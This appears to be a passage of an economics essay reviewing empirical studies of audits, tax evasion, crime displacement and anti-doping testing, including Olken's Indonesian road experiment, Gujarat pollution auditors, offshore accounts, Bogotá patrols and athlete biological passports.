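But false accounts also harm people outside the company by leading investors to put money into failing businesses. A company can keep inflating its estimates until it collapses, as Enron did. After the first few years under the Act, companies also had to correct published accounts less often, and the corrections were less severe. Since researchers disagree about how much real management increased, nobody can say with confidence whether the exchange was bad.

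### Village roads in Indonesia

A randomized experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,900. Officials could steal by billing for more sand and rock than they used, or by claiming wages for villagers who had worked for free. After the funds had been awarded, Olken told the 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that the government would certainly audit their project. In the other 325, the chance of an audit remained about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

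To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft. Villagers didn't know about the engineers until they arrived, so officials couldn't prepare for them as they could for the audit.

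In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The difference for roads alone narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The evidence is stronger when culverts and other small works are included, with 29.1% of spending missing under the usual chance of an audit and 19.9% when an audit was certain. Villages that the auditors had already visited during construction had no less money missing than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit, rather than the visit itself, seems to have reduced the missing spending.

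The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and Olken found signs that corruption had shifted to hiring. When an audit was certain, the chance that an official's relatives had paid work on the road rose by about 8 percentage points relative to other villagers. For relatives of the project's head, the increase was about 14 points. About 30% of all households surveyed had someone working on the road for pay.

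Officials who expected an audit did not hire more people with many social ties in the village, as one would expect if they had simply wanted workers they could trust. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence of favoritism suggestive but "by no means definitive".

Even if the extra hiring of officials' relatives was favoritism, it was too small to cancel the benefit of the audits. About 30% of respondents were related to a village official, so an 8-point rise in the share of them hired comes to roughly 2.4% of households, or one in 12 of those with paid work. Unskilled labor made up about a fifth of spending on the roads, so by this rough estimate, less than 2% of spending moved to officials' relatives, who presumably did some work for it. Missing spending fell by more than 8% of the total.

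About a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor records, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

Olken also tried to increase villagers' oversight by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Villagers had good reason to protect their own pay and much less reason to check how much rock was delivered. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzed the experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending overall,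 but only where no audit was coming.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Olken made audits more frequent but did not change the auditors. The auditors were the problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must submit yearly pollution audits and, at the time, chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but measuring a textile plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

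Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

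The table shows airborne particle readings from the final season. An auditor who wants to clear a plant without attracting attention would naturally report a reading just below the limit.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. At plants that chose their auditor, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing auditors with more honest ones.

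The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The volume of wastewater had not changed, so the plants had not just diluted it. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of extreme readings.

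The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator made random assignment part of its permanent system in 2015.

The plants may have cleaned up partly because the audit measured something close to the harm. A company can satisfy its accountant and still mislead investors by cutting research, but a plant with an honest auditor has fewer ways to get a good reading without polluting less. It could still dump waste elsewhere, and the final survey would have missed it because it sampled wastewater at the outlet and air at the boiler chimney.

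The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants cut their pollution most. Plants only slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report, and their emissions barely changed.

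## Where does tax evasion go when some income becomes visible?

In Gujarat, an engineer had to go back to the factory to check an auditor's reading. Tax authorities can check most people's income without visiting anyone, because employers and banks report the wages and interest they pay. A computer compares these third-party reports with each person's tax return and flags any return that declares less.

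An auditor who reads a plumber's accounts sees only the jobs the plumber wrote down. But an employee who wants to hide wages needs the employer to misreport them too, and the employer has a reason to refuse, because deducting wages lowers its own tax. Matching the two records works only if they are independent, and an employee who owns the company can make them agree. Similarly, a second chlamydia test helps only if the same mutation can't defeat both tests.

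Matching also costs little. In the inspection game, the violation rate was the cost of a check divided by the average harm it prevents. If a check costs 0.05 instead of 5 and still catches every violation, the rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

### What auditors find in Denmark and the United States

Most people run little risk of an audit, so a theory like Allingham and Sandmo's suggests that many of them should cheat. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) investigated why so few do. They ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

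The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was so little left to correct. So most Danes seem unable to cheat on most of their income, whether or not they want to.

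*Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) analyzed three later rounds of Danish random audits, covering 18,985 people. About 60% of the self-employed had made errors in their returns, deliberate or not, compared with about 10% of employees and retirees. Unpaid tax came to only 2.2% of the total owed. The auditors checked every line of the return, so they would probably have noticed if employees had invented deductions to make up for their visible wages, but they could have missed work paid in cash.

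American estimates show the same pattern in more detail. The table gives figures the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published in 2016, as quoted in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025).

| What the IRS receives | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax deducted in advance | Wages | 1% |
| Substantial reports | Interest, dividends | 7% |
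| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 19% |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors' profits, rent | 63% |

The latest IRS projections, for 2022, put misreporting at 1% for wages and about 55% for income with little or no reporting. They put the tax that Americans failed to pay voluntarily and on time at $696 billion, or 15% of what they owed. These projections rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so they can't show whether people have recently become more honest. The next update was due in fall 2025 and is late, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

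The IRS also adjusts its estimates for evasion that auditors miss, which roughly triples the total. Alstadsæter and colleagues think this adjustment is poorly supported.

Neither country's figures show what would happen if the authorities started receiving reports on income that used to be private. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment because it lets them, and they might look for another way to cheat if their income became visible.

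### Ecuador's firms raise their revenue and their costs

Ecuador made one part of firms' accounts, their revenue, visible after they had filed their tax returns. Companies there list their purchases from each supplier to claim deductions. The tax authority could estimate a supplier's revenue by adding up these purchases and supplementing them with data from banks, customs and credit card companies. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 firms that had declared less revenue than it had estimated and asked them to correct their returns.

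*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that most firms didn't reply to the tax authority's emails. Between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the round, so detection alone had little effect on most firms. Some messages never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

In the two rounds where the email stated the authority's estimate of the firm's revenue, 36% of the firms that filed corrections declared exactly that amount. Firms that raised their declared revenue added about 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. In the other round, the email mentioned a discrepancy but not its size, and firms added only 36 cents. The authority had selected firms somewhat differently in that round, but the gap suggests that firms admitted only what they thought the authority already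 knew. Even the authority's estimate was usually too low, because it left out most cash sales to consumers.

The firms also increased their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. Companies pay tax on profit, so what matters is the difference:

0.93 × (1 − 0.96) ≈ 0.037

Each dollar of revenue the authority had found added less than 4 cents to taxable profit. The emails brought in about $2 million in tax. They would have brought in around $23 million if the firms that responded had declared the missing revenue without changing their reported costs.

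Honest mistakes are an unlikely explanation. Among the firms that raised their reported revenue, 38% had originally declared none, and it is hard to overlook a whole year of revenue. Firms also tended to add costs that are difficult to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

But some of the added costs may have been real. In 26% of all company tax returns, the firm had claimed lower costs than records from its suppliers and customs showed. Carrillo and colleagues attribute this to how the tax authority picks firms to audit. It looks for unusually low profit as a share of revenue, so a firm that hides profit has a reason to report both lower revenue and lower costs.

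A firm with revenue of $1 million and costs of $900,000 might want to declare only $20,000 of its $100,000 profit. It can report revenue of $200,000 and costs of $180,000, which gives an ordinary-looking profit margin of 10%. If the tax authority then finds revenue of $600,000, the firm can raise its reported costs to $580,000 and still declare a profit of $20,000. It still evades the same amount of tax without inventing any costs, but its reported margin falls to 3.3%, which might attract an auditor.

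Because the tax years were over, the firms could change only their paperwork. The study therefore measures a change in reporting and shows that the hidden profit largely stayed hidden. It doesn't show how firms would behave over many years if they knew that the authority was checking their reported sales against other records. Danish wages differ because an employer's report covers nearly everything that determines an employee's tax, whereas a report of a firm's revenue leaves out the costs it can deduct. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments might limit deductions to costs that are easy to verify.

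### Why random audits find so little among the richest

Random audits are usually the best way to measure evasion, because the tax authority doesn't choose whom to examine. Guyton and colleagues studied 105,167 American taxpayers whom the IRS audited at random for the years 2006 to 2013. Across most of the income distribution, people failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income. The richest 0.01% seemed to leave only 0.6% unreported.

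The IRS's other audits show that the richest 0.01% must have underpaid by more than the random audits implied, which was less than 0.05% of the tax they owed. The agency also audited about 17% of this group each year because it suspected them or because they were rich, and its auditors recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed.

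About 45% of the highest-earning Americans' income comes through partnerships and similar companies that pay no income tax themselves. The owners pay it on their share of the profits. Auditors examining an owner's return usually checked that it matched the company's report but rarely examined the company's books. If the company had understated its profit, the return and the report contained the same error. Random audits of owners found less than 5% of this income missing, but when the IRS randomly audited 4,515 companies of one common type in 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left out about 20% of their profit.

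The audits also missed money in foreign banks. Guyton and colleagues identified 187 people who had gone through a random audit and later disclosed a foreign account for the first time. Auditors had caught fewer than five of them. Before the 2009 tax year, auditors did not specifically check whether people had declared foreign accounts. Even after they began checking, they caught fewer than five of 41 people who later disclosed accounts in tax havens. Danish random audits exclude offshore evasion by design. An auditor who suspects it passes the case to a specialist unit, and the audit study doesn't include what that unit finds.

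Evidence about offshore evasion came from a leak that tax evaders had not prepared for. In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, copied the records of its 30,412 clients, and in 2008 he gave the records to the French government. They identified the real owners even of accounts held by shell companies, which exist mainly to hold assets and can hide who owns them. The tax authorities in Denmark and Norway found that 90% to 95% of the clients they investigated had not declared their accounts.

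Alstadsæter and colleagues matched the leaked files to Scandinavian tax and wealth records. Almost 1% of the richest 0.01% of households had hidden money at HSBC, which managed only about 2% of the world's offshore wealth. If nobody used more than one bank, about half of these households had money hidden offshore somewhere. HSBC's clients kept about 40% of their wealth there, so the share of the group's wealth that was hidden would be:

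(1% ÷ 2%) × 40% = 20%

If hidden investments earned slightly more taxable income than declared ones, as the full calculation assumes, the richest 0.01% evaded an estimated 25% of their taxes. Random audits had found less than 5% in every wealth group. The estimate depends on uncertain figures for total offshore wealth and ranges from 12% to 40% under extreme assumptions. Separate data from tax amnesties also point to widespread evasion. About 14% of the richest 0.01% of households in Norway and Sweden combined came forward to declare hidden wealth.

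Guyton and colleagues suggest that the rich use more sophisticated methods because these have a fixed cost. Spending $20,000 to hide income well would be worthwhile for someone who would save $1 million in tax but not for someone who would save $5,000. Rich people also face more audits, which makes good concealment more valuable to them. Alstadsæter and colleagues doubt that a fixed cost can explain the pattern, because setting up a shell company costs only a few hundred dollars. They put more weight on the banks' incentives. Each additional client makes a leak more likely, so a bank that helps people evade tax does best with a few very rich clients. Under either explanation, the people with the most tax to evade had the best access to methods that random audits missed.

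### What happened when foreign banks began to report

In 2008 the American authorities began a crackdown on offshore evasion. They took legal action against foreign banks and reduced penalties for people who came forward. Between 2009 and 2011, 31,752 people living in the United States disclosed accounts in tax havens for the first time. The accounts held $124 billion, or about 12% of what Americans are thought to have kept in tax havens in 2007. Guyton and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the crackdown also led people to report much more income from such accounts. Evasion on this money fell because its owners began to pay tax on it. But the figures cover only those who chose to come forward, and in Scandinavia the very richest evaders were slightly less likely than others to do so.

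An earlier European reform mostly led people to rearrange their accounts. From 2005, a European Union directive made Switzerland and other havens either tax the interest European residents earned there or report it. It applied to accounts held in people's own names but generally not to those held by companies. Alstadsæter and colleagues note that the directive greatly increased the use of shell companies by Europeans with Swiss accounts. The money could stay in the same bank under a company's name.

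Governments have since greatly expanded reporting. In 2014 foreign banks began to report Americans' accounts to the United States, and in 2017 other countries began to exchange bank information automatically under a common standard, which more than 100 have now joined. The standard requires banks to identify the owners of many shell companies. Deposits in tax havens fell after automatic exchange began, but evasion may have fallen less, because some of the money seems to have moved into real estate, which the standard did not originally cover, and to the United States, which has not joined.

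It is harder to tell whether Americans replaced offshore accounts with evasion through their own companies. Partnerships and similar companies now account for more of the income of the rich, and the IRS audited only about 0.05% of these companies in 2019, a rate over 80% lower than in 2011. Guyton and colleagues think evasion through them may have grown substantially, but they had no data to measure the growth. The companies' share of income has been rising since the 1980s, long before the crackdown, so most of the rise can't be a response to it.

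## Does enforcement move crime or prevent it?

When foreign banks began to report on their clients, some of the hidden money seems to have moved into real estate. Criminologists call this displacement, a shift of the unwanted activity to a place, time, method or type of offense that is less closely watched. Suppose police start to patrol a street where burglars work at night. The burglars might move to the next street, come in the afternoon, climb in at the back instead of forcing the front door, or switch to stealing cars. If they all did one of these things, the patrol would not reduce the total amount of crime.

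But burglary might also fall on nearby streets that the police never patrol, perhaps because burglars know that patrols have increased but don't know exactly where. The criminologists Ron Clarke and David Weisburd named this effect diffusion of benefits in 1994.

### Why displacement is hard to measure

Suppose two neighboring streets each have 100 burglaries a year. Police patrol the first, and 20 burglaries move to the second, leaving 80 on the first and 120 on the second. A researcher who compared the two streets would conclude that the patrol had prevented 40 burglaries, when it had prevented none. The same comparison underestimates the patrol's effect when the benefit spreads to the second street, which is called diffusion. If the patrol prevented 20 burglaries on the first street and 10 on the second, the researcher would count 10 prevented burglaries instead of 30.

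Researchers therefore draw a buffer zone around the patrolled area, often a ring one or two blocks wide, and analyze it separately. They compare the patrolled area with similar areas farther away, and the buffer zone with the rings around those areas. A narrow ring misses offenders who travel farther, while a wide one includes so many streets that a few displaced burglaries are hard to distinguish from normal variation. A buffer zone also shows only whether crime has changed location, so it misses a burglar who turns to online fraud.

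### What the reviews found

In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations allowed 574 checks for displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%, and where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. But one would expect similar percentages if no crime moved and nearby crime counts varied by chance. The reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide.

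Later reviews focused on policing. Hot-spot policing concentrates officers in the small number of places where about half of a city's crime happens. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 78 tests of this approach. Researchers reported a noteworthy reduction in crime or disorder in 62 of them. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomized experiments. In 46 of the tests, researchers had looked for displacement (crime moving nearby) or diffusion (crime also falling nearby), and overall diffusion was more likely. Turchan and Braga (2024), in *The effects of hot spots policing on violence*, found no evidence that violent crime moved elsewhere, but they reused data from the 2019 review, so this is not independent confirmation.

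Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reviewed programs that try to prevent serious crime by dealing with problems such as public drinking and abandoned buildings. Of 30 tests for effects on nearby crime, 14 found only diffusion (crime fell nearby too), three found only displacement (crime moved nearby), three found a mixture and ten found neither. Across the 22 tests with usable figures, crime near the treated places fell relative to crime near the comparison places. The review calls this a 24% reduction, but its reported ratio of about 1.24 implies a fall of about 19% (1 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.81).

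*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), a draft paper on an experiment in Bogotá, argued that this kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Some studies measured nearby crime only a block or two away, and some measured it after the extra policing had ended. In one earlier review, eight of 13 estimates of the effect on nearby areas had p-values below 0.001, a level of precision that even the far larger Bogotá experiment did not reach.

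### Extra patrols in Bogotá

In 2016 Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets, each running from one intersection to the next, to receive extra police patrols, better city services, both or neither. For eight months, officers spent 77 minutes a day on 756 of the streets on top of the usual 92. The city assigned 201 streets to receive services such as street lighting repairs and rubbish collection, including 75 that also got the extra patrols. It hired no more officers. Arrests did not rise, so any fall in crime came from deterring offenders rather than locking them up.

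The draft gives these estimates for crimes reported to the police:

| | Change over eight months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| On treated streets | −101 | |
| On streets within 250 meters | +914 | |
| Total | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime, total | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime, total | −177 | −894 to +347 |

The patrols accounted for most of the increase on nearby streets, adding about one crime for every 60 streets. A study with 30 hot spots could hardly detect a change that small. But the Bogotá estimate could itself easily be due to chance, and it turned slightly negative when Blattman and colleagues counted the treated streets nearby instead of only checking whether there were any.

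The version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that Blattman, Green and colleagues published in 2021 ruled out a reduction of more than 2% in the city's total crime. That is good evidence against widespread diffusion, but it is little help in judging whether the patrols prevented crime locally. Without the program, the treated streets would have had about 650 of the city's roughly 40,000 reported crimes, so even eliminating all of them and displacing none would have cut total crime by only about 1.6%.

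The difference between the changes in property and violent crime is somewhat better supported (p = 0.07) than either change alone. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. A thief who still wants money can steal a phone two streets away, but two drunk men who would have fought may have calmed down by the time the police leave.

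CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from George Mason University, reports that crime fell 45.6% on the streets that received both patrols and services. The draft gave the drop as 57% and included a caution, because there were only 75 such streets and they had started with more crime than the others.

### Importers in the Philippines

A study of customs duties gives clearer evidence of displacement. By late 1989 the Philippine government required private inspectors to check shipments from nine Asian countries before export, partly to stop importers from understating the value of their goods. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split up their goods or declared false values to stay below the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990, and shipments between $500 and $2,500 became much more common. They became rarer again after it lowered the limit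 to $500 that November.

Importers could also avoid duty through export processing zones. Factories there could bring in materials without paying duty or having them inspected beforehand, and local informants said some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries with imports from everywhere else, which did not need inspection.

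| Share of imports by value | Nine countries, before | Nine countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500–$5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

In Yang's main estimates, which weight each product by its earlier import volume, the reform reduced the targeted shipments' share of imports by 1.7 percentage points and increased the zones' share by 2.7 points. The total for all three possible ways of avoiding duty, including shipments below $500, rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. Yang concluded that the reform may not have changed total duty avoidance. But the margin of error is roughly 2.5 points either way, so the total may have fallen by as much as 1.5 points or risen by as much as 3.5. Some of the shift may also have been legal, if manufacturers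 moved into the zones and used the materials there.

Yang explains how displacement can exceed the activity it replaces. Splitting shipments is easy to start but expensive to keep up, because every small batch needs its own packaging and paperwork. Using a zone requires a license or a cooperative firm inside it, but after that each shipment is cheap. In a simple version of Yang's model, an importer's gain is:

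gain = duty at stake × share smuggled − *k* × (share smuggled)² − entry cost

The number *k* sets how quickly the running costs rise. Suppose *k* is 100,000 for splitting shipments and 62,500 for using a zone. Suppose also that splitting costs nothing to start, while a zone costs $20,000. Tighter inspection then raises *k* for splitting to 200,000. The table shows the best each importer can do.

| | Small importer ($50,000 duty at stake) | Large importer ($100,000 duty at stake) |
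|---|---|---|
| Splits shipments, before | Smuggles 25%, gains $6,250 | Smuggles 50%, gains $25,000 |
| Splits shipments, after | Smuggles 12.5%, gains $3,125 | Smuggles 25%, gains $12,500 |
| Uses a zone | Loses $10,000 | Smuggles 80%, gains $20,000 |

The same reform halves the small importer's smuggling but pushes the large one into a zone, where it smuggles more than before. Guyton and colleagues gave a similar explanation for sophisticated tax evasion by the very rich. The customs data fit the model, since displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. The link with tariffs also suggests that importers were avoiding duty, not just inspection delays.

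Yang estimated that the reform cost the government $36.8 million over 15 months. Most of the loss came from displacement to the zones, which cost $33.3 million in duty. But the reform would have lost money even if nobody had switched, because inspecting the smaller shipments cost $28.0 million, at a minimum of $225 each, and brought in only $21.9 million in extra duty.

### When crime moves and when it stops

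Some offenses depend on a particular place. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. If the owners put up fences and lights, many thieves are likely to give up, because few other places offer such easy targets. The review of disorder policing by Braga and colleagues is consistent with this. Programs that worked with residents and city agencies to change conditions in a place reduced crime significantly, while those that relied on arrests, summonses and stops did not. However, cities chose which kind of program to run, so other differences between the cities may have contributed.

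Displacement is more likely when offenders have a good substitute. In an Indian experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints, drivers learned where the police were and took other roads. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing* describes this as a strategic response, and predictable inspections caused a similar problem in Chile's fish markets. A checkpoint on the only bridge out of town would be harder to avoid. Philippine importers also had a substitute, but using it was worth the expense only for those with enough duty at stake.

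When enforcement targets one place or method, offenders with a strong and lasting motive find it worthwhile to look for another. In Mexico, drug traffickers moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased. Yang suggests that organized groups are especially likely to switch to methods that are expensive to set up, because they can raise the money. For example, drug smugglers who can no longer rely on airline passengers may hide drugs in shipping containers of legal goods.

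These explanations mostly come from comparing cases after the fact. Researchers have also measured changes of place far more often than changes of method, so hot-spot studies might miss the kind of displacement Yang found. Yang's customs records happened to cover both the old method and its replacement, but they didn't cover goods smuggled in without paperwork.

Even so, displacement is usually only partial, so the evidence does not support the claim that enforcement only moves crime. Most tests of policing that looked for displacement nearby found none. Blattman and colleagues also note that cities with more police tend to have less crime overall, which would be hard to explain if offenders always went somewhere else in the city. They suggest that adding officers may deter crime on every street, whereas Bogotá only changed where its existing officers spent their time.

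## What has drug testing done to doping in sport?

Studies of policing rarely check whether offenders have changed their methods. The history of doping is largely a record of such changes, because laboratories have tested athletes for half a century and investigators later learned what some of them were taking.

### Tests for known drugs

Olympic laboratories began testing for anabolic steroids, which build muscle, in 1976. For years they tested athletes mainly at competitions, so athletes shifted their steroid use to training and stopped in time to pass. East Germany, which ran a state doping program, tested its own athletes before they traveled and kept home those who tested positive. When a laboratory brought better equipment to the 1983 Pan American Games in Caracas, about a dozen American track and field athletes flew home without competing. After the sprinter Ben Johnson lost his 1988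 Olympic title for using a steroid, sports bodies greatly expanded unannounced testing during training.

Laboratories identified steroids by comparing samples with the chemical signatures of known drugs, which gave chemists a reason to make unknown ones. In 2002, Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles found norbolethone, a steroid no company had sold, in an athlete's urine. The laboratory could recognize it because researchers had recorded its signature during clinical trials in the 1960s. Laboratories had no such record for tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), which a California company called BALCO supplied to athletes. The American anti-doping agency learned of THG in 2003 because a coach anonymously sent in a used syringe. Catlin's laboratory identified the residue and developed a test, and several athletes then tested positive.

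According to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*, chemists could make an almost limitless number of steroids not on the banned list. The review describes another way to detect them, using yeast cells that respond to any substance that activates the body's receptor for male hormones. Such a test confirmed that THG was potent.

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Endurance athletes began misusing it soon after it became a drug for kidney patients in the late 1980s. Cycling had no test for it, so in 1997 the sport began to bar riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Canadian Cycling Magazine reports that dopers treated the limit as permission to take EPO until they reached it. A rider whose natural level was 42% could gain eight percentage points,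 while one at 48% could gain only two.

A urine test for EPO arrived in time for the 2000 Olympics. According to *CIRC*, Cyclingnews' summary of a 2015 report by an independent commission on cycling, the test led riders to take smaller doses and use more blood transfusions. A transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood introduces no foreign drug. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues noted in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (2020) that there was still no valid way to detect such transfusions directly.

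### How the biological passport works

In 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the athlete biological passport, which detects the effects of doping on an athlete's blood. Laboratories test each athlete repeatedly, and a Bayesian model flags readings that are unusual for that person. The model starts with the range for athletes in general and adjusts it to the individual as readings accumulate.

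Take hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, with some invented numbers. Male athletes average 150 grams per liter of blood. Their usual levels have a standard deviation of 10, and readings from any one man have a standard deviation of 5 around his usual level. Before a man's first test, the model expects 99% of possible readings to fall between about 121 and 179. Suppose his first five readings average 140. The model weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

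estimated usual level = (150 ÷ 10² + 5 × 140 ÷ 5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 5 ÷ 5²) ≈ 140.5

His expected range narrows to between about 126 and 155. A reading of 165 would have looked normal at his first test but is now above his range. Cycling's old limit, by contrast, was the same for everyone.

The real passport combines several markers, including the share of young red cells, which shows whether the body has recently sped up or slowed red cell production. Changes in the blood can outlast the drug that caused them, so the passport covers a longer period than a test for the drug. It can also reveal transfusions, as well as drugs that no laboratory has seen. WADA added a similar profile for steroids in 2014.

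But blood also changes for innocent reasons, such as training at altitude. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review, finds the passport fairly robust to these influences, but experts still have to interpret a suspicious profile before anyone brings a case. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 violations established with the passport's help. However, the passport is weak at detecting very small doses of EPO.

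A drug like THG could escape a chemical test and still work at full strength. Smaller changes in the blood are harder for the passport to detect, but they also give the athlete less of an advantage. This is a little like ivory poaching, where the tusks that hunters could see were also what they wanted.

### When the laboratory itself cheats

Both kinds of test work only if the people running the laboratory are honest. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly took athletes' urine samples out of the laboratory at night and replaced them with clean urine the same athletes had provided months earlier. Better drug tests would not have detected the doping, because the urine being tested was clean.

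As with THG and the hidden accounts at HSBC, the crucial information came from an insider. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the laboratory, described the scheme to the *New York Times* in 2016. An investigation for WADA by the law professor Richard McLaren confirmed it and concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from a wider effort to hide doping. Proving individual guilt was harder, and in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned sanctions against 28 of the athletes for lack of evidence.

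Host countries still help to run testing at many major events. Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) describes draft rules due to take effect in January 2027. Under these rules, the host's anti-doping agency should not choose which athletes to test, and its staff should not collect samples from their own country's athletes. The reasoning is the same as in Gujarat, where auditors reported more pollution once factories could no longer choose who audited them.

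### How much doping do the tests miss?

About 1% of samples test positive. That rate is a poor measure of how many athletes dope, because someone who used a drug in winter may have none left in the body by summer, and some positives come from accidental use. Anonymous surveys can ask about a whole year, but athletes have to trust that nobody can trace their answers.

In August 2011 a team led by the psychologist Rolf Ulrich used a method that protects each athlete at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea. Athletes thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell on the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to, but the researchers could work out the overall rate:

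share answering yes ≈ (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × doping rate)

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics had doped, and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games that December.

A second survey of the same athletes in Daegu gave a much lower figure. It listed four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and athletes reported only how many were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, estimated from these answers that 21.2% had doped, with a 95% range of 9.7% to 32.7%. They suspect that the first survey's estimate was too high because many athletes answered the birthday question when they should have answered the doping question. Since about half of birthdays are in the first half of the year, such mistakes pull the estimate towards 50%.

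By the formula, though, a true rate of 21% would produce an estimate of 44% only if nearly four in five of the athletes directed to the doping question answered the birthday question instead. Petróczi and colleagues also point out that where births go unrecorded, people often use 1 January as a birthday. Athletes who thought of someone with that birthday would be directed to the birthday question and answer "yes". About a fifth of the athletes would have had to do this to explain the whole gap. Together, these errors could explain some of the gap, but athletes who lied about doping would have lowered the estimate.

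The second survey has problems too. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so the four should add two to the average count, and any doping should raise it further. The average in Daegu was only 1.8, which taken literally implies a negative doping rate. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that 32% of athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low number. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, assumed instead that athletes lost count or deliberately left out some true statements, and estimated from the same answers that at least 36.7% had doped.

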